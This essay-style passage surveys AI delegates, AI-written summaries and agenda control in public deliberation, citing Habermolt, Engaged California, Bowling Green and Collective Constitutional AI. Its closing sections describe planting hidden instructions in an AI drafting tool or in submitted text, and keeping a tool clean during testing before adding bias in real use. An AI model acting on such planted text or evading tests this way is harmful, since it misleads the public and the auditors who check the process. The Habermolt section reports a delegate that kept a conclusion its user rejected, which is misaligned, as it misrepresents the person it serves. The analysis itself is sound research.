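Virtual democracy also raised the question of how well a voting rule copes with wrongly predicted votes, which matters for newer delegates too. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, by some of the same researchers, proves that the Borda rule is robust to such errors and that a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities, including the Schulze method, is not. Borda adds up points from many comparisons, so scattered errors tend to cancel out, whereas a few errors can reverse a narrow majority.

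Borda has its own weakness, because adding a near-copy of a statement can change the winner. Suppose three people prefer statement x to y and two prefer y to x, so x wins. If someone adds a slightly worse copy of y, which everyone ranks just below y, then x gets six points and y gets seven, so y wins. Delegates that can write their own statements could easily produce such copies, so neither rule is clearly safer.

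### What counts as a faithful delegate

An obvious test of a delegate is whether it predicts what the person would have said. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a different one. On their standard, a delegate is faithful if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person present, or one that is just as good for the participants. More exactly, they measure unfaithfulness by the largest gap

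difference between E[benefit with the person] and E[benefit with the delegate]

across the procedures in which the delegate might take part, where E stands for the average over many runs.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that testing whether a delegate copies each of a person's opinions is both too strict and too lenient. The test penalizes a delegate for wording an objection differently or leaving out a digression, though neither need affect the group's final statement. It can also understate the harm of a small early error, which can change the draft everyone else responds to and have growing effects from there.

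An AI delegate can usually vote as a resident would and still change the outcome of a vote. Suppose it is 90% accurate, matching the resident's choice on nine of ten proposals and wrongly voting yes on the tenth. If the tenth passes by 80 votes to 20, the delegate is still faithful to the resident, because the mistake doesn't change the result. If it passes by one vote, the delegate is not faithful, because the town adopts a law that the resident's own vote would have stopped.

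Under this standard, a delegate for someone who usually loses could vote the wrong way and still count as faithful if that person would have been outvoted anyway. The council would then underestimate how many people objected. Errors that don't change the result individually can also change it together, so it makes sense to test what happens when delegates replace everyone.

Jarrett and colleagues tested delegates that replaced either one participant or the whole group, using records from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had used the Habermas Machine. They trained language models to write the critique that each person would have made of a draft statement, then had the mediator revise the draft using those critiques. With trained delegates, people's predicted agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all in both cases. Untrained models did clearly worse.

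Some of this success may have come from the mediator. When only one critique changed, an AI judge found little difference between the statements produced with good and bad delegates, and the researchers say the mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques. One participant had supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model's critique only agreed with the draft, while the larger model's included this worry. A mediator that ignores unusual objections would make the two delegates look equally faithful.

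The delegates also had an easier job than an absent person's delegate would, because they took over only the critique, after the person had written an opinion on the same question. A model, rather than the participants, judged the results. Jarrett and colleagues intended the method for simulating how a procedure might work, and do not recommend using delegates in place of people who are accountable for a decision.

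### Delegates acting alone on Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where delegates do act for absent people. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, reported in May 2026 that it had accumulated 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. A delegate works in five steps:

1. It interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns in a text profile.
2. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges the profile sufficient.
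3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name.
4. It ranks the candidate statements for the whole group, and can add one of its own if an important position is missing.
5. The Schulze method picks a winner, and the site recalculates the result whenever a delegate joins or a user makes a correction.

Users can also ask for an interview on a particular topic before the delegate writes anything. Low and colleagues compared the two routes using software that scores how similar texts are, up to a maximum of 1. Opinions that delegates wrote alone had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, compared with 0.649 for those that followed a topic interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of those delegates had substantial profiles.

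Delegates that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747). Longer profiles were associated with slightly more similar opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' default view of a topic replaces the information they have about the user.

That is a plausible explanation, but the comparison is weak. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, compared with 766 that delegates wrote alone. People who ask for an interview may hold more distinctive views or choose different topics. The scores also don't distinguish similar wording from similar opinions. A better test would compare the opinions delegates wrote with opinions that the people they represent wrote afterward.

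### Statements people recognise and statements a government can use

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the same opinions from ten deliberations. Two AI judges scored each statement for how well it represented the delegates and how ready it was to become policy. For representation, the judges compared each statement with a baseline that a language model wrote in one go from all the opinions. For readiness, a value such as "we must prioritise ethical AI" scored 1, and a drafted law scored 5.

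| How the statement arose | Preferred to the baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Readiness for policy, 1 to 5 (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates wrote and ranked statements, with the Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One request to a model to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One ordinary request to a model (the baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between specificity and broad acceptance. Statements that suit everyone tend to be vague, because naming an organisation and a deadline gives some people a reason to reject a statement. Counting the same rankings by a different method made little difference.

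The size of the trade-off depends heavily on which model judges the statements. The GPT judge rated the specific statements as representing the delegates badly, while the Claude judge rated them almost as representative as the Schulze winners and much more useful. Both judges relied on the delegates' profiles and opinions, without input from the users, so a statement could score well by matching a delegate that had misunderstood its user. Low and colleagues suggest rewriting the winning statement to make it more specific. People would need to approve the rewritten version, because they might disagree about the added details.

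### Who checks the delegate

Habermolt lets users change their profile, opinion or ranking at any time, and a weekly email points them to the delegate's action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted delegates had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied and some may never have looked at what their delegate submitted, but the figures don't show how many.

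The few recorded complaints show what can go wrong. Delegates tended to overstate. One user, for example, changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Other delegates left out a second position that their user also held. One user could not understand their delegate's opinion and asked for something simpler. Another objected to their delegate's conclusion in favour of world government, arguing that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The delegate conceded the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

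A correction usually updates the profile, which affects the delegate's future opinions but not those it has already given on similar questions. Someone whose delegate has joined 40 deliberations would have to find and fix each past mistake separately. A delegate that saves a user more time by joining more deliberations can therefore also leave more mistakes to correct.

### Simulating voters and lawmakers

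*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, studies AI delegates as a way to let people vote on individual policies instead of choosing between parties' whole programmes. It begins with work from 2024 on 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on data from half of the participants predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also usually beat a rule that assumed people always back their own side's proposals.

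The models predicted the choices of liberals and graduates more accurately than those of other people, so if they voted on people's behalf, they would represent some groups better than others. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's answer. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the models are not ready for use in a full system.

The same predictions were much better for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with everyone. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. Software can therefore help fill gaps in a survey even when it is a poor delegate for any one person.

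A newer part of the thesis simulates politicians. Gudiño-Rosero organised the Swiss parliament's records from 2003 to 2023 into a database for each lawmaker, with votes, speeches and documents linked by topic. He then connected each database to a language model and had simulated lawmakers from the same party deliberate about twelve proposals put to popular votes between 2024 and 2026. The resulting statements often covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, mainly for left and centre parties.

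Official communications are an easy benchmark to beat, since a party campaigning for a yes vote has little reason to advertise its members' doubts. The records are imperfect too, because votes can reflect party discipline rather than conviction, as Gudiño-Rosero notes. But journalists and voters can check simulated lawmakers against a public record, which they can't do with most citizens' delegates. Simulated lawmakers seem more useful for finding disagreements within a party than for making decisions on its behalf.

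### Should delegates take part?

The best argument for AI delegates is that many people would otherwise have no say. A nurse who works nights can't attend two weekends of discussion, but might spend twenty minutes explaining their views to a delegate. Even an imperfect delegate could represent the nurse better than a meeting of people who have time to attend.

This works only if the delegates' errors are reasonably independent. Suppose 520 of 1,000 residents oppose a plan and 480 support it. If delegates misreport one person in ten on each side, the plan still fails, 516 to 484. If they misreport one opponent in ten and no supporters, it passes, 532 to 468, although they made only about half as many mistakes. A default view that many delegates share, as Low and colleagues suspect on Habermolt, is therefore more dangerous than a higher rate of random error, and adding more delegates would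 not remove that bias.

Another objection is that citizenship involves more than having one's preferences counted. People who use an AI delegate miss most of the exchange of reasons that might have changed their minds. Low and colleagues accept this point and say it is an open question whether reading the results could have a similar effect. They also warn that delegates who misrepresent people could distort a decision while making participation look broad. Elected politicians also make decisions for absent people, but they have to defend those decisions in public and can lose their seats.

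WeBuildAI shows that people who use a delegate don't have to become passive. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large charities and sometimes small ones, and realised while writing a scoring rule that size should not matter. A staff member learned that volunteers minded long drives less than she had assumed. But the participants spent several hours over a year building and checking their models, the kind of effort delegates are supposed to save.

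That effort is easier to justify when the same kind of decision comes up thousands of times, as with food donations, and when people can see the results and adjust their models. Delegates are harder to justify for a single contested question, such as whether to close a hospital, where people may not get a second chance to correct them. A convener who accepts delegates' opinions on such a question could at least ask each user to approve the text first, and report separately any opinions that no human has read.

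## Recruitment, the question and the duty to respond

A delegate or a summary can pass on only the views of people whom a process reaches. Suppose a council wants to cut a bus route and hears mainly from car owners. A more accurate summary of their views would still leave out the passengers who would lose their bus. A process can also reach the right people and have no effect, as when vTaiwan's participants agreed on rules for selling alcohol online and a new government withdrew the bill. No tool can fix either problem, so it matters whom a convener invites, what it asks and whether it responds.

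### Open invitation and selection by lot

An open invitation lets anyone who hears about a process join. It can reach thousands of people cheaply, but it attracts those with spare time or strong feelings, and getting more responses doesn't correct the imbalance. If 30% of residents oppose a new road and opponents are three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they will make up about 56% of the responses, whether 200 people answer or 20,000.

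Selection by lot usually has two stages. The convener writes to thousands of households at random, and people who are willing to serve fill in a form about their age, education and so on. Software then draws a panel from these volunteers. A campaign can't easily fill the panel with its supporters, because it doesn't control who receives a letter. But usually only a few people in every hundred accept, and graduates tend to accept more often than others. A simple draw from the volunteers would reproduce that bias, so conveners set quotas that make the panel match the population.

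Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose a panel of 10 needs five non-graduates, and 100 people volunteer, of whom only 10 are non-graduates. Each non-graduate then has a 50% chance of a place, and each graduate has about 5.6%. An equal lottery would give everyone a 10% chance, but the panel would have only one non-graduate on average.

### Drawing a fair panel

In that example the quota alone fixes the chances. With several quotas, a careless draw can make them far more unequal than they need to be. For example, a pool of 20 volunteers might contain nine male graduates, nine female non-graduates, one male non-graduate and one female graduate. A panel of two must have one man and one woman, and also one graduate and one non-graduate. The two large groups can form 81 suitable pairs, and the other two volunteers form one more. If the software picks any suitable pair at random,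 those two volunteers each have a 1 in 82 chance, or about 1.2%, while everyone else has about 11%. Giving their pair a 10% chance and sharing the other 90% equally among the 81 pairs would give all 20 people exactly 10%.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, developed an algorithm that finds lotteries of this kind. Write pᵢ for volunteer i's chance of a place:

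pᵢ = the total probability of all the panels that include volunteer i

The algorithm makes the smallest pᵢ as large as the quotas allow, then does the same for the next smallest, and so on. A real pool has far too many possible panels to list, so the software builds up the lottery gradually:

1. It finds a few panels that meet every quota.
2. It calculates the lottery over those panels that makes the smallest chance as large as possible.
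3. It searches for another panel that would raise the smallest chance further, adds it and recalculates.
4. When no such panel exists, it fixes the smallest chances and moves on to the next smallest.
5. The convener draws one panel from the finished lottery.

On data from ten real assemblies, this method gave people much fairer chances of being selected than the best earlier method. Conveners had already used it to select more than 40 assemblies when the paper appeared.

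The algorithm is fair to volunteers, but not necessarily to the public. Non-graduates who volunteer may be more interested in politics than other non-graduates, and an education quota won't reveal the difference. Quotas also rely on volunteers filling in their forms honestly. In the first example, a graduate who posed as a non-graduate would raise their chance of selection from 5.6% to about 45%.

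A list of quotas can also omit a group that matters to the decision. If the ten riverside residents from the earlier example were among 100 volunteers for a panel of 10, about a third of random panels would include none of them. A convener that knows the decision affects flooding should set a quota for riverside residents.

### A million votes in Bowling Green

In 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, held an unusually large consultation by open invitation. Residents had a month to answer the question "What Could BG Be?", BG being Bowling Green, the county's main city. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran the exercise with InnoEngine, a local consultancy. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports that nearly 8,000 people shared 3,940 ideas and voted more than a million times. Residents voted through Polis, and Jigsaw's AI tool sorted their ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

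Turnout was about 5% of a county of 150,000 people, which is high for a planning consultation. The average participant cast more than 125 votes, so many must have spent considerable time on it. But with almost 4,000 ideas, the average idea received only about 250 votes, from roughly 3% of participants. Because participants selected themselves, their roughly one million votes can't show what the other 95% of residents wanted.

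County leaders had framed the problem before the public joined. Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026), the strategic plan that came out of the process, begins with Doug Gorman, who became the county's elected head in 2023 and was concerned about a projected rise in population to 233,000 by 2050. That summer, more than 40 local leaders attended a workshop to imagine the area at twice its size. Residents could later propose almost anything, but the exercise largely took growth as given. This is understandable because a county can't stop people from moving there, but its decisions about land and housing affect how many come.

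Local leaders also interpreted the results. About 100 volunteers, in eight groups covering subjects such as housing and tourism, reviewed the public's ideas and combined them with their own. InnoEngine then merged the groups' reports, with guidance from a steering committee of officials from the county, the city, the planning commission and the chamber of commerce. The groups included people from a refugee organisation, the NAACP and Habitat for Humanity. The plan lists most members with an employer or organisation, and only three simply as local residents.

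The county received the plan on April 30, 2026. Its nine priorities are a shared story about the region, new kinds of talent, support for start-ups, lifelong learning, career pathways, land use and infrastructure, quality of life, wellness, and a cycle of five-year plans. Some of the plan clearly matches how residents voted. They strongly favoured protecting farmland and widening the choice of housing, and the plan proposes to consider agricultural protection zones and promote a variety of housing types.

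A match like this is weak evidence of influence, because the leaders might have proposed the same things anyway. The plan doesn't connect any of the nine priorities to particular ideas or vote totals. It also calls for a larger convention centre, but residents can't tell from it whether the public or the tourism industry wanted one. Listing the relevant ideas and votes beside each priority would have made this clear and taken little work.

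So far the plan is a set of recommendations. It proposes more rounds of public feedback and milestones after one and three years, and leaves most details to the organisations that would carry it out. Planners are also using the votes to prepare the county's next comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment. That may be the more important use, because zoning decisions, unlike a vision for 2050, are binding.

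### Wildfire survivors in Los Angeles

California has made online deliberation a regular state programme, Engaged California. It started in February 2025 with survivors of the previous month's Los Angeles fires.

Participation figures differ depending on whether they count sign-ups, invitations or people who logged on. CalHR's *Sign up now to create a more efficient, effective, and engaged government* (2025), an invitation from the state's human resources department, mentions more than 8,000 sign-ups. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* says that the state invited more than 3,000 affected residents to take part. An opinion article carried by ArcaMax puts the number who logged on at just over 900. Treating sign-ups as participation would therefore overstate participation about ninefold.

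The survivors had some influence over the agenda. They rated the importance of ten topics, and the state used the results to develop 19 policy options. Participants then cast 3,977 votes on those options. Their five priorities were burying power lines, improving the water supply for firefighting, keeping communications working in a disaster, listing sources of financial help, and providing staff to guide people through permits.

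Officials promised that these priorities would inform and guide the recovery. The state then published a list of actions, including burying some power lines, opening one-stop permit centres, and providing more than $100 million in mortgage relief. Several items closely match what survivors asked for. But the list also includes clearing the debris within six months of the January fires, and the deliberation ran until August, so the final plan can't have caused that work. Without dates for the other decisions, it is hard to tell which of them the survivors changed.

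Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, is more favourable and sees the pilot as an example of detailed public input leading to coordinated government action. Weinberg works with Carnegie California, a partner in the programme, but acknowledges the pilot's weaknesses. The short, written exchanges suited people who had just lost their homes but were a poor way to settle difficult trade-offs. The state also faced limits on paying participants, which makes it harder for people on low incomes to spare the time. Weinberg recommends some random selection, independent evaluation and public records that link particular contributions to official responses. Supporting the claim that the input led to the action would require such records.

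### State employees and a ranking that never came

The second process, later in 2025, asked state employees how to make government more efficient. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *State employees share ideas on making California government more efficient* (2026) reports 1,469 participants over ten weeks. The state employs more than 247,000 people, according to an earlier announcement by the same office, so about one in 170 took part. Most were frontline staff. *"Engaged California" Deliberative Democracy Survey Results* (2026), from the state supervisors' association ACSS, reports that 23% of those who gave their position were managers or supervisors.

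Engaged California's *What we heard* describes the platform as a place where people can "share, refine, and rank ideas that drive change." The team published 10 themes and 65 subthemes from the employees' comments, however, rather than a ranking of solutions. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* explains that the team had planned to use a language model to extract each proposed solution and count which came up most often. But people wrote long comments with a lot of context and several ideas at once, and the extracted solutions were too different to match and count.

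This was the honest choice, and the team took sensible precautions. Researchers first sorted a random sample of comments by hand, the model applied their categories to the rest, and people checked the labels. They found that the model sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to a confusing comment. Still, a theme such as "process improvement" is much easier for a government to accept than a proposal to abolish a particular form. Employees lost the chance to show that a few hundred colleagues wanted the same specific change. A second round in which they voted on a short list of proposals would have given them that chance.

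The state's main example of a response is a group of 21 innovation fellows, who have explored ways to spare grant applicants from entering the same information repeatedly. One employee had asked for this kind of data sharing. But the fellowship began in July 2025, before employees had started commenting, so the comments may have influenced its projects but not its creation. A new network for employees who want to share ideas is more likely to be a result of the comments, because the state says it set up the network after the report showed demand for it.

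### California asks everyone about AI

The first process open to every Californian began on May 7, 2026. Participants answered questions about AI in their work, its effect on the economy and what the government should do. The questionnaire closed on July 2, and Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) says small group discussions followed. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) had promised that these groups would reflect the state's workforce. The organisers asked people who completed the questionnaire whether they wanted to be considered for the groups, so selection could correct for age or occupation but not for an interest in AI.

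*California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) quotes an order from the governor telling departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable". This is stronger than a promise to listen, though each department presumably decides what is practicable.

The governor announced the resulting report on October 13, 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the three themes with the most support were making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. None of these is mainly about jobs, although the questionnaire was. Participants may have used a narrow question to raise what worried them more, in which case the organisers deserve credit for reporting it. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants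 or name any new decision that followed from the report. It includes only a statement that the recommendations will help guide policy and add to existing measures, which is too little to judge whether the order has had any effect.

### What the California law requires

A state law passed in September 2026 will make the programme permanent from January 2027. The first draft would have let the director of the Office of Data and Innovation choose the topics and decide which recommendations to implement, according to the analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2103* (2026). Under the final version, set out in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), the leaders of the two legislative chambers and a cabinet secretary choose the topic. Outside organisations that help pay for a process may not choose its topic or take part in it.

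The first draft of the law required the office to ensure that participants reflected California's diversity, but the final version requires it only to solicit participation from a diverse group. The weaker duty is more realistic for an open invitation, since no office can force people to join, but selecting participants by lot, with quotas, would have made the original duty achievable.

Each year the office must report which earlier recommendations the state implemented and whether they helped with the problem. That should make it harder to forget a process after the initial publicity. Agencies must help with outreach and data, but the law doesn't require them to respond to the recommendations. An agency could therefore ignore a recommendation without explaining why, and the report would show only that it wasn't implemented.

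An official can fairly be expected to accept or reject each recommendation by a set date and give a reason. Participants could then judge whether the reason was good, which they can't do if they are told only that their views will "inform" policy. The official would not have to adopt the recommendations, since participants may not have seen the whole budget and elected officials also have to answer to people who took no part.

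### A panel between two open rounds in Camden

Waves, a €1 million trial led by the British think tank Demos, combines open participation with a panel. Its first trial, in the London borough of Camden, concerns social care for adults. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes four phases:

1. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care.
2. A panel of 41, chosen at random from those residents to reflect the borough's population, discussed the priorities in three online sessions.
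3. The wider public responds to the panel's ideas.
4. The panel considers the responses and reaches its conclusions.

The open rounds can turn up concerns that the 41 panel members would not think of, and the panel has time to work through trade-offs that a questionnaire can't handle. The open rounds also give other residents a chance to object before the panel finishes. But the panel came only from people who had answered the first question, so someone who was too busy caring for a parent to respond had no chance of selection, however fair the draw.

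The panel had no trained facilitator for some of its discussions, and software nudged people who had not spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views in these discussions, but there were long silences, and one participant reported that two others had hardly said a word. Demos concludes that it is too early to say whether groups can do without human facilitators, which seems right.

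The third phase was under way in January 2026, and a second trial was planned in South Staffordshire. Demos explains how the rounds feed into each other but mentions no commitment by Camden Council to answer the panel's conclusions. Without one, even a well-designed exchange between the panel and the public could end with no reply from the council, which provides the care.

### Anthropic's public constitution

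Companies that build AI also make decisions that affect many people, and some have asked the public for input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a document that describes how they should behave. The organisers recruited about 1,000 Americans, selected to reflect the adult population by age, gender, income and region, and asked them on Polis what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

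Anthropic removed statements that were irrelevant, duplicated or impossible to implement, and turned those with broad support across groups into a public constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with the company's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

The company then trained one model on each constitution. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. This comparison is better evidence of an effect than any of the government processes offers, because the other model shows what would have happened without the public's rules, but it covers only two models in a laboratory.

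Anthropic had presented the project as research and had not promised to adopt the results, but in March 2024 it added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the experiment. One principle is a small share of what the public proposed, but voters in Warren County cannot expect even one traceable change from their county's plan.

There is no good evidence that public input shaped the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026. The new document replaced the company's list of principles with a long explanation of the character and judgement it wants Claude to have. Anthropic described feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no new public vote. Some of the 2023 ideas may have survived, since many were close to Anthropic's own views from the start. A company can drop a public process more easily than a government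 can, because the participants can't vote on who runs the company.

### Participation is easier to measure than welfare

Thousands of people will evidently give time to a public question when taking part is easy and the question concerns something close to them. Online tools make it cheap to involve that many people, and a small panel can consider the question in more depth. The cases suggest that officials find it much easier to collect views than to show what they did with them.

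None of the government processes was set up to measure whether anyone's life improved. Suppose rebuilding permits in a burned neighbourhood took 120 days before the survivors published their plan and 60 days afterwards. The plan might be the cause, but staff might also have gained experience, or the governor might have waived some rules. If permit times in a similar neighbourhood with no such process fell from 120 days to 65, the deliberation probably saved about five days, not 60. California's new yearly reports will cover whether problems improved, but without a comparison, improvements that would have happened anyway could easily be attributed to a process.

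A convener serving several similar places could choose at random which of them deliberates first, then measure the results in all of them before the others begin. That isn't possible after a single disaster or for one county's plan. Officials can run an easier test by writing down and dating their intended decisions before they read the public's answers. If they then change course and say why, the process has probably influenced them.

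A deliberation can be influential and still leave the wider community worse off, so the measurements have to include people who took no part. Mortgage relief and faster permits mainly help survivors who owned their homes. A tenant who left Los Angeles after the fire gains little from either and was probably harder to invite.

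## How control of the system can become control of the result

A process may overlook tenants by accident, but the people who run it may also want a particular result. They can often get it without altering or miscounting votes, mainly through agenda control, the power to decide which options a group votes on and in what order. AI adds to this power when it writes the options as well as presenting them.

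### Choosing what people compare

Suppose a town has three equal groups of residents and three plans for an old factory site: X (flats), Y (a park) and Z (offices).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | X | Y | Z |
| Group two | Y | Z | X |
| Group three | Z | X | Y |

If the council offers only X and Y, X wins with the votes of groups one and three. If it offers Y and Z, groups one and two choose Y. If it offers X and Z, groups two and three choose Z. Each plan can win by two to one, so the council can get the plan it prefers by leaving out the one that would beat it.

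Two rounds of voting don't solve the problem. If residents first choose between Y and Z, and the winner then faces X, X wins. In this town the last plan to enter always wins. A ballot with all three plans would take this power away from the council, but the Schulze method would then produce an exact tie, and whoever wrote the tie-breaking rule would decide.

A longer series of votes can leave everyone worse off. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voters and four policies, A, B, C and D.

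| | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| Voter one | D, A, B, C |
| Voter two | B, C, D, A |
| Voter three | C, D, A, B |

The group starts with D. Only the chair can make proposals, and the chair likes A best and D least. The chair first proposes C, which beats D by two votes to one, then B, which beats C, and finally A, which beats B. The group ends with A, even though all three voters prefer D.

Ali and his colleagues prove that voters can't prevent this by looking ahead. If the voters reject the first proposal, C, the chair still has two rounds left, enough to get from D to B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, so they accept C.

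The general result requires that the chair can adjust each proposal after the previous vote, and that there are enough rounds and a known last one. The chair has much less power when talks can continue without limit. The result also requires that, unless the chair's favourite policy is already in place, there is always some policy that both the chair and a majority prefer to the current one. Ali and colleagues show that in standard models this last condition almost always holds when a decision has three or more dimensions, such as cost, location and timing. A chair can therefore gain power by bundling separate issues into one package.

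### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Those examples depend on preferences that run in a circle. Agenda control also works when everyone's views fit on a scale, as *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) showed for public budgets.

Suppose a town spends nothing on youth services, and only one department can propose a budget for them. The median resident wants to spend $4 million a year, and the department wants $10 million. If residents judge a budget only by its distance from their own ideal, the median resident considers $8 million as bad as spending nothing. A proposal of $7.9 million therefore passes, with the support of the median resident and everyone who wants more. A $4 million proposal would beat it if someone else could make one.

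The department's power depends on what happens if residents say no. For a fallback below the median resident's ideal, the limit is:

highest budget that can pass = just under (2 × the median resident's ideal) − the fallback

| Budget if residents vote no | Most the department can get |
|---|---|
| $0 | Just under $8 million |
| $2 million | Just under $6 million |
| $3 million | Just under $5 million |
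| $4 million | $4 million |

Oddly, as Romer and Rosenthal point out, residents may therefore do better if the department can spend some money without asking them. If it could always spend $3 million, it could no longer threaten them with a budget of zero, and the final budget would be much closer to what most of them want.

Oregon's school budget votes provided a real test. Districts needed voters' approval for budgets above a legal limit, which depended on what each district had spent in 1916. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal report in *The twilight of the setter?* that before 1987, the budget a district fell back on if voters rejected its proposal was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending, so districts were much less able to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative.

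The model assumes a single vote in which everyone takes part and the proposer knows exactly what voters want. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Real voters can reject an offer and wait for a better one, or follow the advice of a group they trust. Lupia (1992) included credible endorsements in a model of when referendums serve the majority and when they serve organised minorities that control the agenda. The Oregon result suggests that the basic idea holds despite these complications, at least for school budgets.

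### When an AI writes the options

A drafting system gives its controller several of these powers at once. Suppose the town asks a language model for 16 statements about the youth budget, and all of them recommend spending between $6 million and $8 million. Residents rank the drafts honestly, and the $6 million draft wins because it is closest to what the median resident wants. A majority then endorses it over spending nothing. An auditor who recounted the votes would find no mistake, because the bias is in the drafts. The bias might come from a hidden instruction, or from training data in which most reports on youth services recommend spending more.

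An AI that writes the background material can also change what people *believe* the fallback is. If the department could spend $3 million anyway but its leaflet implies that a no vote means closure, residents will accept $7.9 million when they would otherwise have refused anything above $5 million.

A system that predicts how each resident will rate a draft would also help its controller ask for close to the most that voters would accept. A department in 1978 had to guess that limit, and if it asked for too much it could end up with nothing. The predictions would reduce that risk.

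Like the chair, the Habermas Machine puts a new proposal up against the winner of an earlier vote. It isn't designed to steer the group towards a particular policy, but someone could design a similar system to do so without changing any other step, including the honest vote at the end.

### Who can use this power

The convener picks the question, and that choice can decide much of the result even without any software. In June 2026, three council members in Colorado Springs held a town hall with moderators from Braver Angels, a non-profit that works to reduce polarisation. According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Springs residents share their thoughts on homelessness, polarization at town hall* (2026), the organisers had limited the evening to homelessness and polarisation without announcing it. Dozens of people had come to talk about data centres. The organisers turned some away, others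 chose to leave, and about 40 residents stayed. A moderator also cut off someone speaking about division within the city's leadership.

The organisers reasonably explained that homelessness had produced the widest range of strong feelings in a survey of people who might attend. But a council that wanted to avoid discussing data centres could have held the same meeting. A convener can also ignore the group's answer, as Taiwan's new government did on the rules for selling alcohol online.

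The toolmaker writes the model's instructions and sets the defaults, which are easy to overlook. If a reporting tool by default hides any theme that fewer than 2% of people mention, those themes will be missing from the reports of every town that leaves the setting alone. The toolmaker can also replace the model for all its clients on the same day, and a small council might not notice.

Participants have less power than those who control the system, but participants with money can learn to write submissions that the tool favors. A resident usually submits one comment. A trade association could privately run the language model the tool uses, try thousands of versions of its submission, and send the one that the summary repeats most fully. Publishing a tool's instructions lets outsiders check it but also helps anyone who can afford such testing.

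### Deliberate manipulation and unintended bias

The same distortion can be deliberate or accidental. The table separates problems that people have observed from ones that current tools would allow.

| Who | Observed | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | A town hall shut out the topic that dozens of people came to discuss, apparently without meaning to silence them | Commissioning several AI summaries and publishing the most convenient |
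| Toolmaker | AI summaries cover minority views less well, with no sign of intent | A hidden instruction to favour one side |
| Participants | Machine-generated responses made up about three-quarters of a British consultation on vapes, which was almost certainly deliberate | Tuning submissions on a private copy of the tool |

The charity experiments belong between the "observed" and "possible" columns, because an AI facilitator seemed to shift money away from one charity but the finding needs repeating. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a clearer case of accidental distortion. It cites researchers who used language models to summarise public comments sent to an American telecommunications agency and found that the models often made subtle but significant changes of meaning. Lazar and Manuali also expect that when more is at stake, people will try to steer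 these systems by hiding instructions in the text they submit.

Bias is harder for others to find when it is deliberate. A company that wants a fair tool will welcome tests and correct any bias found, but someone who wants a biased tool can leave it unaltered during testing and add a biasing instruction only when the real consultation begins.

Officials can bias a result in their favour without planning to. Language models can produce a different summary each time they run. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of putting the council's favourite theme first. If officials run the tool ten times, there is an 89% chance that at least one summary will do so. They might ask for another version whenever a summary looks wrong to them, and stop when one looks right, without thinking of this as cheating.

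### How control becomes hard to undo

A single biased consultation does limited damage if the next one can correct it. But control becomes entrenched if each consultation makes the next one harder to challenge.

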